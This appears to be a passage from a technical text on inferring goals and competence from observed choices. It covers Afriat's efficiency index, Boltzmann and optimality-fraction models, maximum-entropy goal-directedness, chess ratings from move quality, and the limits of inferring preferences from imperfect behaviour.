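Every calculation so far starts from a utility function that the observer already knows. In the early 1970s the economist Sydney Afriat found a way to compute an efficiency from purchases without specifying one. His critical cost efficiency index is the largest e, up to 1, for which some utility function U satisfies, at every purchase t,

U(xₜ) ≥ U(x) for every basket x that costs at most e times what the person spent on xₜ.

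Strictly, it is the limit of the values of e that work. At e = 1, the person always buys the best basket she can afford. At e = 0.9, her basket only has to be at least as good as every basket that costs at least 10% less. The definition excludes utility functions that allow the buyer to be fully satisfied, because otherwise a constant U would fit any behaviour.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two purchases. With quantities multiplied by ten, and apples and pears as the goods, it looks like this:

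| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 apples, 8 pears | 10 | 5 |
| Week 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 apples | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the shopper spent 10 when she could have bought the week 2 basket for 5, so she apparently prefers the week 1 basket. In week 2 she spent 10 when she could have bought the week 1 basket for 8, so she apparently prefers the week 2 basket. No utility function that favours more fruit fits both choices. If we multiply the budgets used for comparison by a fraction e, the first comparison counts only while 10e is at least 5, and the second only while 10e is at least 8. Just below e = 0.8 the second comparison no longer counts and the choices stop contradicting each other, so the index is 0.8.

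With more purchases, contradictions can also run through chains, as when A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out these contradictions. It is easy to check for any given e, so a computer can find the index by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Polisson and Quah (2024) attribute the index's popularity mainly to this ease of calculation in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*.

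The index is a share of money, which has a natural zero, so there is no baseline to choose, but it is not a share of utility. Many empirical papers say that a consumer with an index of 0.8 "wastes" 20% of her income, and Echenique objects that the index doesn't support this. The shopper could have bought each basket in the week when it was cheaper, for 13 in total instead of 20, a saving of 35%. Echenique recommends a more exact interpretation by Polisson and Quah. If the index is 0.8, there are utility functions under which she could never have reached the same utility for much less than 80% of what she spent. Under every admissible utility function, there is at least one purchase on which she could have saved 20%, or very nearly 20%.

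The index is therefore a best-case estimate. Suppose the shopper wants as many pieces of fruit as possible. She could have bought her 12 pieces for 6 in week 1 and her 10 pieces for 5 in week 2, so her efficiency at the worse purchase is 0.5. In utility, measured from having no fruit, she reached 60% and 50% of what her budgets allowed. As long as her real goal is among the utility functions considered, the index can overstate her efficiency but can't understate it.

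A single bad contradiction can also determine the score. Echenique compares two consumers who each switch between two sets of preferences. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both score 0.8 on Afriat's index. The Houtman–Maks index, which measures the largest consistent subset of the choices, separates them. Alice's choices become consistent after dropping one of ten, and Bob's only after dropping five. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) still describes Afriat's index as the most common measure.

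### Scores from 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index in an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. Each of 1,182 adults made 25 choices. In each, the participant divided points between two accounts along a new budget line, which set how many points in one account she had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round, chose one of the two accounts with equal probability, and paid the participant a quarter of a euro for each point she had put in it.

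The average score was 0.881. About 45% of participants scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested, and 23% were perfectly consistent. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random along each line, and their scores averaged 0.659. Interpreting the index requires a baseline like this. On a scale from random choice to perfect consistency, the average participant was about 65% of the way up. The average score from random choice also depends on the experiment's design. A person who makes a single purchase always scores 1, and more purchases along crossing budget lines give more chances for a contradiction. This makes comparisons between experiments risky. The mean of 0.96 for doctors in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, for example, comes from a different kind of decision.

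The score seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher. This association remained when Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and other characteristics. It doesn't establish that better decisions produced the wealth, and the estimate is fairly imprecise, with 517 households in the main analysis.

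A high score shows that a person's choices fit some goal, possibly an odd one. A participant who puts every point into the blue account scores a perfect 1, because she behaves as if only blue points had value. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points are more expensive, she could have had the same odds of a larger prize. Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts and prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the money should be consistent across both sets. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The mirror test reveals more because it uses the observer's knowledge that the goal doesn't depend on the account's colour.

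The index does not detect consistent mistakes, such as the commuter's possible misjudgement of the routes. Choices can also be consistent without any reasoning. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes worms that choose food as if maximising utility, and notes that passing the test does not establish that the chooser reasons.

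## How the two estimates are related

With a known goal, an observer can often calculate the temperature from the share of attainable utility, or the share from the temperature. The link between them is entropy, which measures how random a distribution is. For a distribution p over complete paths ξ, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ).

Entropy is zero when one path is certain and greatest when all paths are equally likely.

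### The most random policy at a given utility

Of all the distributions over paths with expected utility u, the one with the greatest entropy is the path-level Boltzmann distribution

p_β(ξ) = exp(β U(ξ)) / Z,

where U(ξ) is the utility of the path, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β takes the value that gives an expected utility of u. To prove it, let q be any other distribution with the same expected utility. Then −Σ q log p_β = log Z − βu. The right side depends on q only through u, so it stays the same if p_β replaces q on the left, and it therefore equals H(p_β). Subtracting H(q) gives

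H(p_β) − H(q) = Σ q(ξ) log(q(ξ) / p_β(ξ)).

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive unless the two distributions are the same, so q is less random than p_β when they differ. Expected utility rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of U, so exactly one β gives each expected utility between the utilities of the worst and best paths.

The optimality-fraction model includes every policy whose utility is at least b + α(V* − b). If random choice has a utility below that threshold, the most random policy in the set is the Boltzmann policy whose utility equals the threshold. Otherwise, the most random policy is random choice, with β = 0. This is the case for the commuter when the baseline is the worst possible journey and α is 0.5, because the utility of random choice is 58% of the way from that baseline to V*.

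With random choice as the baseline and α = 0.7, the threshold is −4.375. These four policies all reach it:

| Policy | Takes the direct train | Wrong platform, per visit to the interchange | Expected utility | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs at the interchange | 37.5% | 0% | −4.375 | 0.92 |
| Never takes the direct train | 0% | 12.5% | −4.375 | 0.38 |
| Path-level Boltzmann, β = 1.34 | 34% | 1.8% | −4.375 | 0.94 |
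| Action-level Boltzmann, β = 1 | 27% | 4.7% | −4.373 | 0.91 |

The usual argument for the Boltzmann policy is that it assumes nothing about the commuter beyond the utility she reaches. This justifies the policy for an observer who knows nothing else, but it gives no reason to think that people are as random as their competence allows. The most random policy also depends on how the observer lists the options, as did the Boltzmann forecasts discussed earlier.

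The path-level result is exact when the outcome of each action is certain, as it is for the commuter. When outcomes depend on chance, the quantity to maximise is the entropy of her actions given what she has seen. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that exactly one policy maximises this entropy at each attainable utility in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under chance. That policy applies the exponential rule to soft values.

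Applying the exponential rule to Q* generally gives a different policy. In the table, the action-level policy reaches almost the same utility as the path-level one with less entropy. It is as random as possible at each step for a given expected Q* at that step, but it ignores how a choice now affects the room for randomness later. The two rules agree only if the expected gap between V_soft and V* in the next situation is the same for every action. This holds for a single decision and for the additive task, where an answer doesn't affect later questions. It fails for the commuter, because choosing at random loses no utility on the direct train but a lot at the interchange.

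### One total on two scales

For n observed paths with average utility Ū, the path-level log-likelihood is

ℓ(β) = n (β Ū − log Z).

Z doesn't depend on what the person did, so β̂ uses only the average Ū from her record, as does the estimated share. Both estimates rise with Ū, the share in a straight line and β̂ along a curve, so they always rank people doing the same task in the same order. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the maximum causal entropy model has the same property in expectation, although in a short record luck can make the utility a person obtained differ from the utility she could have expected.

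Suppose the commuter takes the fast train on all 100 evenings and goes to the wrong platform on ten. Her neighbour takes the direct train on 30 evenings, choosing carriages at random, and never makes a mistake at the interchange. Both average −4.3, so both reach 76% of the possible gain over random choice and have a path-level β̂ of 1.61.

The action-level estimate uses a sum of losses instead. The identity in the previous section, which equates regret with the sum of the losses from single choices, is a form of the performance difference lemma. Researchers usually credit this lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002), who studied when a small change to a policy will improve it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work from 1960. The lemma compares any two policies. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) state the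 version needed here, in which one policy is optimal, in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*.

The proof uses the fact that Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of the immediate utility rₜ plus V*(sₜ₊₁). The expected loss at step t is therefore the expected value of

V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁).

When we add up the steps, the intermediate V* terms cancel, leaving the value at the start, minus the total utility obtained, minus the value at the end. The value at the end is zero because nothing remains to gain, so the sum is V* − V(π), the regret. Blanchet and colleagues note that the argument doesn't rely on a particular optimal policy, so it still works when several actions tie for best.

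Now write d(s, b) for the loss from taking action b in situation s, and dᵢ for the loss from the demonstrator's i-th choice. Subtracting V*(sᵢ) from every action value at choice i leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, and the action-level log-likelihood becomes

ℓ(β) = −β Σ dᵢ − Σ log Σ exp(−β d(sᵢ, b)).

The demonstrator's chosen actions appear only in the first term, through their total loss. Dividing that total by the number of runs gives an estimate of regret, and dividing the regret by V* − b gives the shortfall from a share of 1. The Boltzmann method compares the same total with the loss that the model predicts in the situations she reached. These situations affect the second term, so people with equal regret can get slightly different estimates:

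| | Commuter | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss over 100 evenings | 30 | 30 |
| Share of possible gain | 76% | 76% |
| Path-level β̂ | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Action-level β̂ | 1.23 | 1.16 |

The commuter gets the higher action-level estimate because she faced the interchange, where errors have serious consequences, every evening, while her neighbour faced it on only 70 evenings.

The methods also differ in how they calculate uncertainty. The path-level model gives the commuter's β̂ a standard error of 0.20, using the variance of journeys under the fitted model. Her real journeys vary more than that, because her rare errors add 30 minutes each. If she repeated the 100 evenings many times, the standard deviation of β̂ would be about 0.37, so the standard error of 0.20 is too small. An interval for the share based on her actual journeys wouldn't understate the uncertainty in this way.

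### What the Boltzmann model adds

The optimality-fraction model describes a person only by the utility she reaches, so only evidence about her utility can refute it. The Boltzmann model also describes the pattern of her errors, which the observer can test separately.

The action-level model assumes that errors are independent given the situation. If a student takes the same 100-question test twice and misses ten questions each time, the model predicts that the two sets of errors will share about one question. Missing the same ten both times would refute the model, because it would show that her errors persist. Her share of the attainable utility is the same whether or not her errors repeat.

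Under the Boltzmann model, worse errors must also be rarer, at an exact rate. If an error that loses 1 unit of value has odds of 1 to 3 against the right choice, an error that loses 3 units must have odds of 1 to 27. The commuter's record contradicts this. The action-level fit predicts that she would make the smaller error, taking the direct train, on about 23 evenings and the larger error, going to the wrong platform, twice. She never took the direct train, and she went to the wrong platform ten times.

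Finally, under the model, equally good actions must be equally likely. If a neighbour always sits in the front carriage, her behaviour refutes the model after a few evenings, although her choice of carriage has no effect on her regret. She may prefer the front, in which case the utility function is wrong, but the test can't distinguish an error in the utility function from an error in the noise model.

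### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn the link between utility and entropy into a measure of how strongly behaviour suggests that someone is pursuing a particular goal. For a given utility function, they collect the most random policy at every attainable utility. They then find the policy in this collection that best predicts the observed behaviour and compare it with uniform random choice:

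MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_maxent(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ],

where the maximum is over the collection, the sum runs over the decisions, and k is the number of actions available at each.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-predicting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. Doubling the utilities leaves both scores unchanged, so the scores don't depend on the units of utility.

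When the utility function is known, the score and β both depend on behaviour only through expected utility. The score is the entropy a person must give up, relative to random choice, to reach her level of expected utility. The commuter and her neighbour both score 0.56, which is 40% of the maximum of 1.39, although both have a share of 76%. Someone who does as badly as possible can score as high as someone who does as well as possible, since neither result is likely to happen by chance. The score is therefore a poor measure of competence unless the observer also checks whether the person does better than random choice.

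The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from one top corner to the other while wind pushes it towards a cliff. In the first experiment, the agent took random actions with a probability that ranged from 10% to 90% and otherwise acted optimally. It scored 2.4 at 10% and only 0.20 at 50%. For comparison, the optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment, where the goal was a single square. An agent can lose a lot of utility by taking random steps near a cliff, which probably explains why even a few lower the score so much.

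The second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of the optimal policy each time. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as goal-directedness falling as the task gets easier, although the last score is slightly higher than the one before. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent rewarded only for reaching those squares.

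A perfect performance is guaranteed the maximum score only when the optimal policy is unique, as this second experiment shows. If trains from both platforms got the commuter home in 40 minutes, a perfect record would score 0.69 instead of 1.39, while her share would still be 1. This is a serious flaw in a measure of competence. It is easier to defend if the score measures evidence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because an easy goal is more likely to be achieved by accident. At the extreme, if the utility function is constant, no policy is evidence of a goal.

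### Chess ratings from moves

Researchers have applied both kinds of measure to chess, which provides a large body of real choices. Players have Elo ratings calculated from their results. A master is rated about 2200 and a world champion about 2800. Chess programs play much better than people and can evaluate every legal move, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The simplest measure is how much a player loses per move, on average, compared with the program's best move. This is the same kind of quantity as regret per move, with the program's evaluation as the utility.

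Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a relative of the Boltzmann model instead. If a move is worse than the best one by a scaled loss δ, its probability is

p = p₀^(1/y), with y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The parameter s measures sensitivity to small differences, with lower values meaning more skill, and c measures how consistently the player avoids poor moves. Setting c = 1 and making the probabilities proportional to y would give a Boltzmann model with β = 1/s. Regan and Haworth got better results with their own conversion, and the fitted c was close to 0.5. If the best move has probability 0.5, their fitted values give a move with a scaled loss of 0.1 a probability of 12% for players rated 2700 and 21% for players rated 1600.

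They used games between players of nearly equal rating, skipping the first eight turns and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Some of the results for 2006–2009 are below, with average losses in scaled pawns.

| Elo rating | Fitted s | Chose the program's first move: predicted / actual | Average loss per move: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
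| 2400 | 0.100 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 48.2% / 47.7% | 0.099 / 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 46.5% / 45.0% | 0.119 / 0.125 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 46.4% / 45.4% | 0.117 / 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

Both measures follow the ratings closely, except that players rated 1800 come out slightly better than those rated 1900 on each. By both measures, players with a given rating were about as good in 2006–2009 as in 1976–1979, so ratings had not inflated. For players rated 2500, s went from 0.091 to 0.093 between those periods, and the actual average loss went from 0.068 to 0.071.

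An ordinary Boltzmann fit by maximum likelihood always reproduces the observed average loss. Regan and Haworth's curve might not, and they report that fitting it by maximum likelihood gave very inaccurate predictions of both average loss and agreement with the program. They instead used a method that compares predicted and actual frequencies across percentiles.

The games also provide evidence about the Boltzmann assumptions. When several moves tied for best, players chose the one listed first significantly more often, so Regan and Haworth gave the later ones a penalty of 0.03. Their model treats each turn as independent, although they acknowledge that players follow plans over several moves. In a later working draft, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) argues that independence is close enough to the truth in a large sample, but he widens the intervals by a factor of 1.4 after early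 tests suggested they were too narrow.

Regan turns the two fitted parameters into a single rating by calculating the average loss they imply on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. The rating is 3571 − 15,413 × average loss. The fitted model therefore also produces an average loss, but one measured on the same positions for everybody, whereas a player's own average loss depends partly on how difficult her positions were. Adjusting for difficulty this way requires an evaluation of every reasonable move, while the simple average requires evaluations of only the best move and the one played. For tournaments with the very highest-rated fields, the formula gave an overall rating of 2742 from 51,962 moves, close to the players' average Elo of 2760. Ratings for single tournaments varied more. The formula gave 2626 for one with an average Elo of 2780, and 2904 for another with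 an average of 2789.

Average loss in centipawns has a problem of its own, which *Game Intelligence* (2023) calls its main weakness. The performance difference lemma requires losses in expected utility, and a centipawn doesn't have a constant effect on the chance of winning. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) converts an advantage of c centipawns into a winning percentage:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c)) − 1).

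By this formula, giving up 100 centipawns in a level position loses about 9 percentage points, but going from 900 ahead to 800 ahead loses only 1.5. Regan and Haworth's scaling also shrinks losses when one side is well ahead. *Game Intelligence* also objects that programs evaluate a position as if they were playing both sides, and neither correction addresses this. A risky move that would fail against a program may be the best choice against a weaker human opponent, but both measures would count it as an error.

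The relationship with ratings is less certain at the extremes. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, Regan (2023) reports that agreement with the program's first move rises in a straight line from 1600 to 2700, but that the relationship curves when the data cover ratings from 1000 to 2800. Average loss stays closer to a straight line, but extending that line to zero loss gives perfect play too low a rating. For players rated below 1500, Regan's fitted model often gives ratings 100 to 200 points above their official ones. Some of that gap may arise because the database included German national ratings, which run about 100 points lower than international ones.

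## Inferring the goal and the competence together

When the observer knows neither the goal nor the competence, each model has an ambiguity of its own. Under the Boltzmann model, choices reveal only the product of β and the utility function, because the log-odds of two actions are

log (P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = β (Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)).

A student who gets 90% of two-option questions right has log-odds of ln 9, about 2.2. She may have a β of 2.2 and value a right answer at 1, or a β of 1 and value it at 2.2. More answers to the same kind of question won't show which is true. Even the sign of β is ambiguous. A student with 40 right answers out of 100 may want right answers and have a β of −0.41, or want wrong answers and have a β of 0.41.

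The ambiguity doesn't affect ratios. If the commuter follows the action-level model with β = 1, her log-odds are 1 at the station and 3 at the interchange. An observer who doesn't know β can still conclude that choosing the wrong platform is three times as bad for her as choosing the wrong train. The observer can also work out that she achieves 70% of the possible gain over random choice, because β cancels out of the fraction. So under the Boltzmann model, this share is easier to recover than β.

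This depends on the model being right, which is much harder to check when the goal is unknown. The commuter's record of no direct trains and ten wrong platforms contradicted the Boltzmann model when the observer knew her goal. An observer who doesn't know it will instead conclude that she minds the direct train immeasurably more than the wrong platform. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the model perfectly at any positive β, since the observer can set each action value to (1/β) log P(a | s). The model is testable only if the observer restricts the possible goals, for example by assuming that a minute's delay is equally bad everywhere.

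The optimality-fraction model is ambiguous because, as is well known, every policy is optimal under a constant utility function. Requiring V* to exceed the baseline excludes that case, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the recorded choices and 0 to anything else still gives the person an optimality fraction of 1. Without limits on the possible goals, the observer can therefore never show that someone is incompetent.

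The model does rule out some goals. If the commuter wanted to get home as late as possible, her share measured from random choice would be −54%, so any α above zero excludes this goal. An absolute bound on regret of 0.3 wouldn't exclude it, because she could want to be late but care only a tenth as much about each minute, which would shrink her regret from 2.7 to 0.27.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

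*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can't separate goals from competence. The paper describes a person as a pair of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function gives the observed policy.

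Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. The theorem assumes the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so collecting more data doesn't help. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change what the person prefers, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes much of the remaining uncertainty, though even that may not be enough when the person's rationality is unknown.

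The practical loss can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. For example, suppose an assistant has to choose one of two options for someone, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst possible regret is 2, which the assistant can incur if it simply picks one. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret can still be 1.

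One might hope to escape by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Any compatible pair is enough to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum:

| Planner | Reward function | The commuter, on this account |
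|---|---|---|
| Always outputs the observed policy | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and travels out of habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Wants to board exactly the trains she boards |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Hates boarding these trains and always does what she hates |

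A more reasonable account is that she wants to be home early and sometimes misreads the platform signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such accounts are more complex, since they have to describe biases as well as goals. If we negate both the reasonable reward function and the planner's response to it, the resulting account is about equally simple but has the opposite goal.

Complexity depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the reasonable account the shortest. The argument therefore assumes a reasonable language, which nobody has defined precisely, but it is still a strong case against relying on simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which can't come from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

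The Boltzmann and optimality-fraction models are both assumptions of this kind. Requiring a positive β excludes the third account in the table, and also the first unless the person's behaviour is random. Requiring a positive share of the possible gain over random choice excludes the first and third. Neither requirement excludes the second, in which the commuter wants to do whatever she does. The observer can exclude it only by restricting the goals as well as the competence.

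### Watching someone who is still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much the choice of competence model matters when the demonstrator is learning. Their example is a film service whose user is still learning what she likes. After each choice, a predictor estimates her reward function from the films she has picked, without seeing how much she enjoyed them. They study both a single repeated choice and tasks with several situations.

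The analysis covers two kinds of learner. The *no-regret learner* is the one from the first section, whose total regret over T steps stays within a limit f(T) that grows more slowly than T. The *Boltzmann learner* applies the exponential rule to her current estimates of the films' rewards. These estimates improve, so their total error also stays within f(T). But her β stays fixed, so she still sometimes chooses worse films even after she knows her own tastes.

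There are also three ways to score the predictor. Write R* for the true reward function and Rₜ for the estimate at step t:

- Best-action loss: Σ (R*(best action) − R*(action that is best under Rₜ))
- Policy divergence: Σ KL(Boltzmann policy for Rₜ ‖ Boltzmann policy for R*), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence
- Maximum-norm error: Σ maxₐ |Rₜ(a) − R*(a)|

The sums run over the T steps. A predictor succeeds if its total grows more slowly than T, because its average error then approaches zero. When there are several situations, the predictor estimates action values instead of rewards, and the last two measures give more weight to the situations the learner visits often. The results are the same for one situation and for several:

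| | Best-action loss | Policy divergence | Maximum-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved possible |

For the no-regret learner, the predictor succeeds by copying the learner's previous action. At each step, it assigns a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to all others, so its recommendation is always one step behind the learner. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). With several situations, the predictor copies the last action the learner took in each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

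The impossibility proof uses a learner who always picks the same action. Suppose there are three films and she always watches the first. Her regret is zero whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The largest difference between these two reward functions is 2/3, so any estimate is off by at least 1/3 for one of them. Any predictor's total error over T steps is therefore at least T/3 for one of them. The divergence result has a similar proof, because the second reward function implies a uniform Boltzmann policy and the first doesn't.

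So a no-regret learner can reveal her best action and nothing else about her preferences. This is enough for a service that only has to offer the same films again, but if the first film becomes unavailable, the service cannot infer which of the other two she would rather watch.

The Boltzmann learner's continuing mistakes supply the missing information. The predictor counts how often she picks each action and inverts the Boltzmann formula:

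Rₜ(a) = (1/β) (log frequency of a − average log frequency over all actions) + σ/m,

where m is the number of actions and σ is the sum of their rewards. If she picks three films 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, then with β = 1 and σ = 0 the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. With β = 2 they are half as large. The method therefore needs to know β, and it needs σ to fix the constant that choices don't reveal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues resolve the basic ambiguity of the Boltzmann model by assumption.

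The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the difference between the observed frequencies and the learner's average choice probabilities. It shrinks roughly as 1/√t, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each choice to depend on earlier ones. The second is the difference between her average probabilities and the probabilities she would have if she knew the true rewards, which is at most (β/2) f(t)/t after t choices. Taking logarithms turns these errors in probability into errors in reward but multiplies them by up to 2/(βκ), where κ is the smallest probability of any action. If f(t) grows like √t, the total error grows like √(T log T).

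The factor 1/κ makes good demonstrators less informative about bad options. With β = 5 and two films whose rewards differ by 1, the learner picks the worse one about once in 150 choices. The guarantee also holds only after she has tried every action, which limits its usefulness for a large catalogue. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, the model isn't a realistic account of limited rationality, because a person who followed it perfectly would have to know the exact value of every option.

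The conjectures in the table concern specific rates. For a single repeated choice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total divergence within a constant multiple of β√(mT). For several situations, they conjecture a bound of β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. They show that a small divergence implies a small best-action loss.

For a single repeated choice, a weaker guarantee follows from the maximum-norm result. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best action, and the divergence is at most 2βe. Both totals therefore grow more slowly than T once the learner has tried every action. The question marks concern only how fast a predictor can learn.

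### Learning from people who respond to each other

A similar contrast appears in games, where each person's best action depends on what others do. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that recommends actions to several people, such as routes to drivers. The platform announces how likely it is to make each combination of recommendations, but each person sees only her own recommendation. She uses the announced probabilities to judge what the others have probably been told, then follows her recommendation or deviates. The platform observes her action but not her utility.

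If people always make the best response, different utility functions may produce the same behaviour under every recommendation. If their responses are noisy (*quantal responses*), the platform can learn each person's utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added amount that depends only on what the others do. This ambiguity is harmless because no one can change that amount by her own choice. The result holds for generic games, meaning those without special coincidences among the payoffs. It also requires that no action be weakly dominated, which means never better and sometimes worse than some other action.

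The proof relies on the platform's ability to vary people's beliefs. Suppose the main road saves a driver 20 minutes if it is clear and adds 10 if it is crowded. She is indifferent when the chance of a crowd is two thirds. By finding that point, the platform learns that the possible gain is twice the possible loss, though it can't learn how much she cares about a minute. Under the quantal model, the platform can make such comparisons between any recommended action and any alternative. A best response shows only which road she likes best, so it reveals little about how she compares two roads that are both worse than a third.

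Alanqary and colleagues use an unusual quantal model in which a person never switches to an action worse than the recommended one, and chooses among the remaining actions with probabilities that follow the exponential rule. Their method uses only the set of actions people might choose, not how often they choose each one, so it doesn't need β. The film service does need β, to turn frequencies into rewards. The number of recommendations that Alanqary and colleagues' method needs grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. The method helps platforms that can experiment, but not an observer who can only watch.

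### Narrowing the set of possible goals

An observer who assumes only a limit on someone's regret usually can't identify a single goal, but can find the set of goals compatible with her behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* does this for a combination of optimal and imperfect demonstrators. Let ξ be the known limit on an imperfect demonstrator's regret. In the simplest example, the optimal demonstrator picks option A, the imperfect one picks option B, and what happens afterwards is the same either way. The first choice shows that A is worth at least as much as B. The second shows that the difference is at most ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, the imperfect demonstrator's choice rules out 81% of the reward pairs that the optimal demonstrator's choice allows.

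In longer tasks, the method limits how bad each mistake can be. If an imperfect demonstrator takes an action that the optimal one never takes, the loss from that action is at most

ξ / (expected number of visits to the situation × probability of the action there).

Visits in the distant future count for less if the task discounts the future. Suppose the commuter always takes the fast train, a colleague always makes the best choices, and the observer knows that the commuter's regret is at most 0.3. The cost of the wrong platform then depends on how often she goes there. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a single figure instead of a range:

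| Wrong platform, per visit | Cost under the Boltzmann model | Cost if regret is at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0 to 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0 to 300 |

Under the Boltzmann model, a mistake that a commuter rarely makes must cause a large loss of reward. A limit on regret allows the loss to be large or small, so it gives a wide range of estimates. Unlike the Boltzmann estimate, that range remains valid if the mistake is rare for reasons unrelated to the loss, such as a sign that is usually easy to read.

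Imperfect demonstrators help most when they behave quite differently from the optimal one and still do nearly as well. One who copies the optimal demonstrator adds nothing, and neither does one whose permitted regret is as large as the greatest possible loss. A constant reward function can never be ruled out, because it makes everyone's regret zero. Using imperfect demonstrators also requires more data, since the observer has to estimate how often they take their rare actions. The strongest requirement is an optimal demonstrator whom the observer can identify in advance.

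Economists have also used a limit on regret without an optimal demonstrator, for example to infer what bidders in auctions are willing to pay. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2009) applies the idea to labour supply. The unknown part of the goal is a single number, the elasticity ε, which is the percentage by which people would increase their work if take-home pay rose by 1% and they adjusted perfectly. People may not notice a tax change, or may find it hard to change their hours. Instead of modelling each obstacle, Chetty allows any choice that leaves the person worse off than their best choice by less than a set amount, such as 1% of consumption.

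Even a small tolerance permits large deviations, because utility is nearly flat around its maximum. In a standard model with constant elasticity ε, working a fraction d more or less than the optimal amount costs about d²/(2ε) of earnings. If ε is 0.5 and the tolerated loss is 1%, people can work up to 10% more or less than the optimal amount. Reducing the tolerance to 0.25% only halves this range.

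These deviations can hide a response to a tax change or create the appearance of one. Suppose take-home pay changes by a logarithmic amount Δ and the observed elasticity is e. The true elasticity must then satisfy

|ε − e| Δ ≤ 2√(2εδ),

where δ is the tolerated loss as a share of earnings. The factor of 2 appears because people may be off in one direction before the change and in the other direction afterwards. With δ = 0.01, the bounds are:

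| Observed elasticity | Change in log pay | Possible true elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.03 to 2.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.07 to 0.93 |

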